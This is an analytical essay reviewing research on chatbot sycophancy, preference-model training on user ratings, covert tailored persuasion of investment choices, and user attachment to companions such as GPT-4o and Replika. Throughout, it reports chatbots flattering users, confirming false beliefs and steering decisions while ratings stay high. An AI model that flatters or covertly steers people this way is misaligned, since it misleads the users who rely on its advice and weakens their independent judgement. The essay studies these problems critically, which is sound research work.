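In the experiment with imagined conflicts, the forum had already judged the person to be in the wrong. If the forum was right, participants rated the worse advice higher. The experiment with real conflicts is more lifelike but harder to interpret, because nobody independently judged those conflicts and some participants may have owed no apology.

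Neither experiment included a neutral chatbot or a group that used no AI. People may have preferred the flattering chatbot mainly because the other one called them immoral. The critical chatbot may also have made people more willing to apologise than they would have been without AI. The results show that siding with users earns higher ratings than condemning them, but not how an ordinary, mildly agreeable chatbot compares with no chatbot.

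In the experiment with real conflicts, the researchers collected participants' ratings and only afterward revealed that they had assigned the chatbot's opinion in advance. Asking for a second rating then would have been a good version of the exercise in Williams's *Truth and Truthfulness*, in which people learn how power has shaped their beliefs and consider whether they still hold them. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people might like flattery less once they recognize it.

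### A more flattering chatbot that people liked slightly less

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did include people who used no AI and got a more encouraging result. About 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger or how much tax a household owes. For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly gave them no chatbot, an ordinary chatbot, or a more flattering one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

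The ordinary chatbot was biased towards the user. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the more flattering version. Yet talking to the ordinary chatbot brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, apparently because it still mentioned enough that they had overlooked to moderate their choices. The more flattering version had no clear effect on the gap between them.

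This surprised the experts. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that a flattering chatbot would drive people further apart.

Participants also liked the more flattering version slightly less. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though that last difference could easily be due to chance.

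The two studies are compatible because Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with condemnation, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared flattery with more flattery. People may enjoy agreement up to a point and find anything beyond it useless or embarrassing. The decisions also differed in how personal they were. People's self-respect may well depend on whether they treated a friend badly, but few people's depends on estimating a stranger's tax bill. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery could do more harm in personal matters.

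Conlon and Schwardmann's result is reassuring for anyone who fears that competition will make chatbots ever more flattering, but less so about the chatbots people already use. When they sent the experiment's opening messages to 54 other models, every model supported the user's leaning more than it opposed it. The researchers suggest that companies may already provide about as much validation as users like, and that this amount isn't necessarily good for users.

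### Ratings that train the next chatbot

Ratings also affect how the next chatbot behaves. Developers commonly use them to train a *preference model*, a program that predicts which answers people will like, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that this model scores highly.

A chatbot tells a user that his neighbours really are spying on him, and he gives the answer a thumbs-up because it has made him more convinced. If the company trains on that rating, the next version becomes a little more likely to say the same thing to someone else. The user's altered beliefs then affect people who never held them and might have been horrified by them.

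Waiting for later ratings would only partly solve the problem. Suppose a company could collect ratings both immediately and a month later, with these results:

| Answer | Thumbs-up immediately | Thumbs-up a month later |
|---|---|---|
| Writes an angry message for the user to send | 85% | 30% |
| Helps him work out what he wants to say | 75% | 75% |
| Confirms his false belief that the neighbours are spying | 85% | 85% |
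| Questions the belief | 60% | 60% |

Training on the immediate ratings would encourage both the angry message and the false confirmation. Training on the later ratings would discourage the angry message but still encourage the false confirmation. A company that switched to the later ratings would get fewer complaints about its advice and might wrongly conclude that it had solved the whole problem.

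How far this happens in practice is uncertain. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to score helpful, honest and harmless answers highly. They created 360 conversations in which a user invited a distorting reply, for example by asking the chatbot to make a decision for them, and generated 32 answers to each. Picking the answers the model scored highest neither raised nor lowered the share of distorting answers by much, so the scores didn't strongly reward distortion or reliably discourage it.

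Some of the answers the preference model favoured seem harmless. In one conversation, a user with a deadline hasn't eaten by early afternoon and says he can't think straight, so he asks the chatbot to decide what he should do. One answer orders him to eat and then work for 45 minutes. Another tells him to eat but then asks what sounds more doable to him. The preference model scored the first at 0.838 and the second at −0.139, and the researchers' method classed the first as supporting disempowerment. But the user may reasonably prefer to be told what to do here, and a company that penalised every such answer would be overriding a sensible wish to delegate a small decision.

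Developers now train chatbots on examples generated from written principles as well as on human ratings. Anthropic says its models have become less sycophantic from one generation to the next. But the share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with a thumbs-up also rose, from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later.

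Neither increase shows that Claude was getting worse. As models improve, users complain about fewer broken programs, which would raise the average rating and make personal conversations a larger share of the sample. Users may also have become more willing to discuss their troubles. But a company that looked only at the ratings would have seen steady improvement and had no reason to investigate.

### Accuracy and changed decisions

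Accuracy is the most straightforward alternative to approval as a test of a chatbot's advice. In Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. The more flattering version seems to have reduced errors less, although the difference wasn't always statistically significant, and it raised people's confidence in their answers more. A company that chose between the two by asking users how sure they felt would have picked the more flattering chatbot, which probably helped them less.

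In the same experiment, however, users rated the ordinary chatbot as slightly more useful. Ratings therefore aren't always misleading, but telling which ones to believe required a measure of accuracy.

Checking whether a chatbot's claims are accurate can also reveal harm that users' later ratings miss. An evaluator can investigate whether a user's neighbours are spying on him without asking how he feels about the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues had Claude Opus make such judgements from the conversation alone, so some of the beliefs they classed as false may have been true. Checking accuracy also doesn't help with many of the questions people bring to chatbots, such as whether a man should stay with his girlfriend, because there is no established correct answer to compare the advice with.

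For such questions, researchers can at least record people's choices before and after the conversation. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 participants to rank three real but anonymised pharmaceutical stocks as investments, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The researchers had decided in advance which ranking the AI would recommend. For half the participants, the AI tailored its arguments to their values and circumstances but used the same evidence.

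With tailoring, 59.2% of people changed their rankings, compared with 35.0% without it, and the rankings moved towards the AI's recommendation. But tailoring made no detectable difference to how people rated the AI's correctness, quality, trustworthiness or likeability, or to whether they would use it again. A company could therefore have used tailoring to steer thousands of investments without seeing any change in its ratings.

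Recording decisions reveals this kind of influence but doesn't show whether it was bad. Rahman and colleagues chose stocks that people could reasonably rank in any order, so moving towards the AI's ranking was neither an improvement nor a mistake. People's choices also changed in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, and they improved on the tasks with correct answers. A large change in decisions is a reason to look more closely, as a large difference from the baseline was for Carroll and colleagues' recommender.

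The people on the other side of a conflict could provide evidence too. The man's girlfriend hasn't been talking to his chatbot, so it hasn't led her to like its advice. She has her own interests and may be unfair to him, but she can say whether his message sounded sincere or whether he ever apologised. None of these studies asked people like her. Researchers could ask them, with both partners' consent, and compare couples in which one partner had used a chatbot with couples randomly assigned not to use one.

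When users rate advice right after a conversation, the chatbot has just influenced the preferences and beliefs they judge it by, so they can approve bad advice simply because it was pleasant to hear. If they rate it after acting on it, they have still been influenced, but they may have seen the consequences. They can still approve bad advice if they never blame the chatbot for what went wrong, or if the chatbot has convinced them that nothing went wrong.

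## AI companions and users who demand their return

After OpenAI removed the model GPT-4o from ChatGPT, users campaigned for months to get it back. Their campaign looks like much stronger approval than a thumbs-up, which takes almost no effort. They still wanted the model after losing it, which is roughly the criterion in the removal test.

### GPT-4o is withdrawn, restored and withdrawn again

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 the company replaced it with GPT-5. Willison (2025) pointed out that OpenAI provided no transition period, so the older models disappeared from a user's account once GPT-5 reached it.

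Many users found GPT-5 cold. One wrote in a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes that GPT-4o had helped with "anxiety, depression, and some of the darkest periods of my life" (Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*). Within a day or so, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring the model back for ChatGPT Plus subscribers. By 12 August every paying user could select it again, and Altman pledged to give "plenty of notice" before any future removal (VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*). He later admitted that the company had botched the launch (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*).

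On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, six months after restoring it for paying customers only. It said that it had used the protesters' feedback to improve the personality of newer models, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that percentage covers everyone who uses ChatGPT, it understates demand among the paying customers who could choose the model. It also amounts to 100,000 people for every 100 million users.

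### What the protesters wrote

Two studies examined posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covered 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for practical purposes such as running a creative business. Some users had named their companion and thought it could not survive a change of model. One wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

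For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and sorted them with GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from the same family as the disputed one. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship, and 31% mentioned the model's style or the quality of its answers. Another 29% appealed to users' rights, and 28% to the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could fall into two categories.

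Neither study shows how common these views were among users. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, and Wu's came from 6,270, which averaged ten posts each. Users who didn't mind switching to GPT-5, or were relieved to be rid of GPT-4o, had little reason to use the hashtag.

The appeal to rights doesn't depend on whether GPT-4o was good for anyone. One user compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent snatching away a child's plate, which would be a fair complaint even if the food were bad. Lai found that 52% of posts describing the change in coercive terms such as "forced" also used the language of rights, compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. The coercive group contained only 31 posts. Those posts were no more likely than the others to express grief. An evaluator can therefore agree that OpenAI owed its users more notice without knowing whether the model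 had benefited them.

### Replika removes erotic role-play

Replika, an app that people use as an AI friend or partner, had provoked a similar reaction in 2023. *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (Tong, 2023) described one user, Travis Butterworth, a leatherworker who was lonely after temporarily closing his business during the pandemic. He designed a companion named Lily Rose, and over three years their friendship became romantic and then sexual.

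According to The Decoder's *Replika reveals a fundamental chatbot dilemma by censoring erotic chats*, users persuaded the company to allow romance by reporting that it helped with loneliness and sadness. These reports may have been true, but they came from people who had already formed such relationships. Some users also complained that advertisements promising erotic content had lured them to the app.

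On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, partly because children could reach sexual content. Replika then removed erotic role-play worldwide. Companions that had returned users' advances now replied "let's change the subject". In March, the company restored the feature for people who had joined before February.

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from before and after the removal. Users wrote about 24 positive and 23 negative posts a day before it, and 60 positive and 141 negative posts a day afterwards. The removal was probably the cause, because the share of negative posts didn't rise similarly at that time of year in 2022 or after a different Replika update. However, software classified the emotions in the posts, and it can detect sad language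 but not diagnose depression.

The researchers also surveyed 101 people from Replika forums. On average, respondents felt closer to their companion than to a close friend, but less close than to a close family member. In another survey, 120 users expected to mourn Replika more than a favourite car, app or brand, but less than a pet.

A person may grieve for a dog that got her out of the house every day, and a gambler may be miserable when the casino closes. The strength of each reaction shows how attached the person was, but not whether the attachment was good for them.

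### Testimony or attachment

On one reading of the GPT-4o protest, the users are the best available judges of what the model did for them. They had used both models, often for personal conversations that no laboratory test would reproduce, and they learned how much the old one had helped them when they lost it. If a friend's phone calls had kept someone going through a bad year and then stopped, nobody would dismiss that person's wish for the calls to resume as a symptom.

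On another reading, users protested GPT-4o's retirement because its warmth had made them attached to it. OpenAI had already withdrawn an update in April 2025 because it made the model too flattering. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement. A company that trains a chatbot to please people may create this opposition without intending to.

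Both readings can be true of the same person, since a companion may help someone through a crisis and then become hard to leave. But they predict different results if researchers measure more than whether users protest.

| Evidence | If GPT-4o was benefiting its users | If attachment alone explains the protest |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being during use | Better than that of similar people without it | No better |
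| Well-being six months after withdrawal | Still worse than that of similar people who kept it | About the same |
| Enjoyment over months of use | Holds up | May fall while the wish to continue grows |
| Blind comparison with the newer model | Users prefer GPT-4o's answers | Users prefer them only when they know which model wrote them |

The first two rows need a comparison group, because users' distress just after losing GPT-4o is consistent with either reading. OpenAI could have created one by randomly assigning the model's remaining users to lose access in February or August, and surveying both groups throughout.

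The blind comparison is harder to interpret. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* tested and rejected the protesters' claim that the newer models were less empathic. That would suggest some users missed a familiar companion rather than a more empathic one. But refusing a substitute doesn't show that the original relationship was worthless, just as a woman who refuses a perfect impersonator of her husband doesn't show that her marriage was. The comparison is also becoming harder to run. OpenAI still offers developers a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, but Wu notes that in February 2026 the company removed the later version that tracked the one in ChatGPT.

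### Four weeks with GPT-4o

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial using GPT-4o, in which researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use. The team had registered its main questions in advance, according to the companion paper *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

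The differences between conditions were small. On a four-point scale, people who used either voice ended the month 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than those who used text. People assigned personal topics were 0.03 points lonelier than those who chose their own, but slightly less dependent on the chatbot. These figures are adjusted for the time people spent talking, which differed between conditions, so they aren't pure comparisons of randomly assigned groups.

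People who talked for longer each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end of the trial, even after adjusting for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, and those having a bad month may have turned to the chatbot more. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across all the conditions. Every participant had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the holidays, caused these declines.

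The trial provides little evidence about the protesters' claim to have benefited, because its participants were paid to talk to GPT-4o, did so for about five minutes a day, and began with very little emotional dependence on it.

### Wanting more and liking less

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues varied an AI's warmth using a *steering vector*, an adjustment to a model's internal calculations that can make its behaviour friendlier or colder by a chosen amount. The friendlier versions joked, expressed feelings and took a personal interest in the user, while the colder ones were formal and distant.

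The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions and to discuss either emotional and personal matters or government policy. Participants had a conversation of five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a separate trial, another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

| Outcome | Friendlier versions compared with colder ones |
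|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was, first session | +11 points out of 100 |
| How engaging the AI was, twentieth session | +4 points |
| Sadness when the conversations ended | +6 points |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +6 points |
| Emotional health after four weeks | No difference (0.00 standard deviations) |
| Loneliness and social connection after four weeks | No clear difference |

Psychologists distinguish *liking* something, the pleasure it gives, from *wanting* it, the drive to seek it out. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes he has stopped enjoying. In this trial, people came to enjoy the friendlier versions less and to feel less understood by the AI, but they grew sadder about parting from it.

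Like the psychiatric patients' mixed answers, this gap suggests that people hadn't simply become easier to please. Friendliness made people sadder to leave an AI without making them measurably healthier or less lonely. If a useless companion can cause as much sadness at parting as a helpful one, then by Bayes' rule that sadness, or a protest expressing it, is hardly evidence of a benefit.

Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that good friendships also lose their novelty. Fading excitement doesn't indicate a problem if the friends come to understand each other better, but participants in this study felt less understood as the weeks passed. However, most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the AI. They may have been reacting to the coming loss of access rather than developing a craving.

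Kirk and colleagues also classed 23% of individual participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. Friendliness accounted for only part of this, since their figures imply that about 25% of people with a friendlier version showed the pattern, compared with about 21% of those with a colder one. Some people probably fell into the category by chance, because daily ratings vary. The friendlier versions added about one case for every 23 people, or one for every 11 when people also discussed emotional subjects.

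The trial also leaves open the possibility that the Reddit user was right about GPT-4o. It measured average effects in the general population, using short conversations with a smaller model. Its results make an average gain of more than 0.05 standard deviations in emotional health unlikely. But if one person in fifty improved by a full standard deviation and nobody else changed, the average would rise by only 0.02, too little for the trial to detect. People who had benefited that much would be especially likely to join a protest.

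Specific testimony deserves more weight than the intensity of the demand because it can be checked. If a man says that GPT-4o helped him return to work and start seeing his sister again, an evaluator can find out whether he did, and whether he stopped doing either after February. Another user wrote "He's my everything", which a person might say about either a very good companion or a very bad one.

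### Reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection"

Chatbot developers have to decide how much reliance to encourage before anyone has this evidence. In its constitution describing how it wants Claude to behave, Anthropic writes, "Acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection". Its example is someone who asks for code and doesn't want to learn to write it. Claude should treat her differently if she has said she wants to improve her own skills.

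The example is easy because getting code from Claude is unlikely to change her opinion of getting code that way, whereas emotional reliance can change a person's opinion of the reliance itself. Suppose a man starts confiding in a chatbot during a lonely winter, though he would previously have found the idea pathetic. By spring, he calls it the best relationship of his life and has thought carefully about why. A year after the company withdraws the chatbot, he might be grateful to have had it or unable to explain what he saw in it. The constitution doesn't specify at which of these times his reflection should count.

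In practice the answer will usually be Claude's guess about the man in spring, since the word "would" requires a prediction. Claude has to make that prediction during a conversation, largely from what he has written there. Asking him to reflect harder may not help if his attachment has also affected what he counts as a good reason, as the cult's conditioning did with Elsa.

Anthropic considers outcomes as well as endorsement. It tells Claude not to foster reliance that Claude can reasonably infer is against someone's interest. It also wants Claude to be "engaging" only in the way a trusted friend is. People return to such friends for the value they provide and not out of compulsion, a distinction close to the one between liking and wanting.

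But Anthropic also wants people to leave conversations with Claude "feeling better off", which is easier to achieve than a lasting benefit. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the friendlier versions improved people's mood right after a conversation, but not their emotional health over the month. Immediate thumbs-up ratings also don't measure lasting benefit.

OpenAI has used a different standard. Wu reports that, in discussing ChatGPT's safety, the company listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements on GPT-4o. This standard can rule out reliance that the user wholeheartedly endorses, but OpenAI then has to say what makes reliance unhealthy. Its retirement announcement also described new controls that let users set how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT is, and someone already attached to a very warm chatbot will presumably turn the warmth up.

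Developers could make the reflection standard more definite by asking people at several times. The lonely man could write down at the start what he hopes to get from the chatbot, perhaps the confidence to see his friends again. A few months later, the company could show him what he wrote and ask whether he approves of how he has changed, then ask again after a fortnight's break from the chatbot. If he approves each time, his endorsement doesn't depend only on how he feels while he is attached. Anthropic wants Claude, when giving emotional support, to show that it cares about the person having other sources of support. This would help too, because friends he still sees can notice a change that he can't.

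### Companion laws in California and China

Lawmakers have mostly regulated AI companions without asking whether users endorse them. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, focuses on disclosure and harm. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published a draft of the country's 2026 rules on human-like AI services. That draft pays much more attention to dependence than SB 243 does.

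| What the law looks at | California's SB 243 | China's December 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Operators must reveal that a companion is an AI if a reasonable person might think it human | Providers must tell users that they are talking to an AI |
| Dependence | Users known to be minors get a reminder to take a break at least every three hours | Providers must assess users' dependence, intervene in cases of addiction and suggest a break after two hours |
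| Harm | Operators need a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must limit minors' exposure to sexual material | Providers must intervene when users are in extreme distress |
| Consent | No general requirement | Guardians must agree before a minor uses emotional companionship services |

Disclosure deals with one kind of deception, but the GPT-4o protesters knew they were talking to software. A companion could meet the Californian law's disclosure requirement and still produce all the attachment that Kirk and colleagues measured. The law's provisions on suicide have the advantage of not depending on users' approval, but they cover only the most serious harm.

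The Chinese draft goes further by forbidding providers from designing their services to create dependence or replace human contact, even if users are content. But dependence isn't always bad, since people depend on close friends and on their medicines. A provider that intervened whenever someone used its service heavily would disturb people it was helping. Rising use with falling enjoyment would be a better warning sign than heavy use alone, although looking for it means monitoring people's most private conversations.

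The draft also requires an easy way to leave and asks providers to give notice before taking a service offline. The notice provision addresses the complaint about rights that many GPT-4o users made. They had no warning of the model's removal in August 2025 and two weeks' warning in 2026.

An evaluator who counts users' demand for a companion's return in the companion's favor is relying on preferences that the companion has had months to shape. Withdrawing the companion leaves users attached to it and may make them feel that attachment more strongly, so a bad companion could easily pass this test if losing it is painful. The reflection standard depends on which version of the user the developer chooses to imagine, so a bad companion could pass that test too if the developer imagines a user who is still attached.
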